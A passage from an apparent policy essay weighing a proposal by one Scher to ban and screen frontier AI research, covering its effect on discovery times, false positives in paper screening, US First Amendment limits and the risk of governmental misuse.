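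A ban could have a large effect even if inspectors missed some violations. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to 1-10% of its earlier level. In the earlier example of ten groups working independently, the first made the discovery after about two and a half months on average. If the rate of discovery falls in proportion to effort, that average would rise to about two years at 10% effort and about 20 years at 1%. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and cheap automated research could make the wait much shorter.

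The harm to science could also be large. Suppose authors submit 20,000 papers a year, 1% of them contain forbidden research, and the screening software correctly classifies 95% of the forbidden papers and 95% of the harmless ones. It would catch 190 of the 200 forbidden papers but also flag 990 harmless ones. More than four in five flagged papers would be harmless, and each would be delayed until a person checked it. The software would probably flag AI safety research often, because that research uses many of the same methods as capabilities research.

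Scher gives the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for review, but they offer limited support for it in the US. The first covers a narrow subject and has hardly been tested in court against a publisher, and the second applies to people who have asked the government for a patent. A general duty to get permission before publishing computer science would be a prior restraint on thousands of researchers. An international agreement wouldn't remove this problem, since a treaty can't override the First Amendment. A limit on large training runs would be easier to defend, because it would restrict what people do with computers and leave them free to write about it.

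Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The risk isn't remote, given the August ruling on the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic. Officials with power over AI papers would find it easier to punish a critic.

Review before publication could also make violations harder to find. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency searches the scientific literature for signs of secret nuclear work, and suggests doing the same for AI. Reporters learned about ChatBIT because its creators published a paper. If researchers expected publishing to lead to an investigation, those with something to hide would stop publishing.
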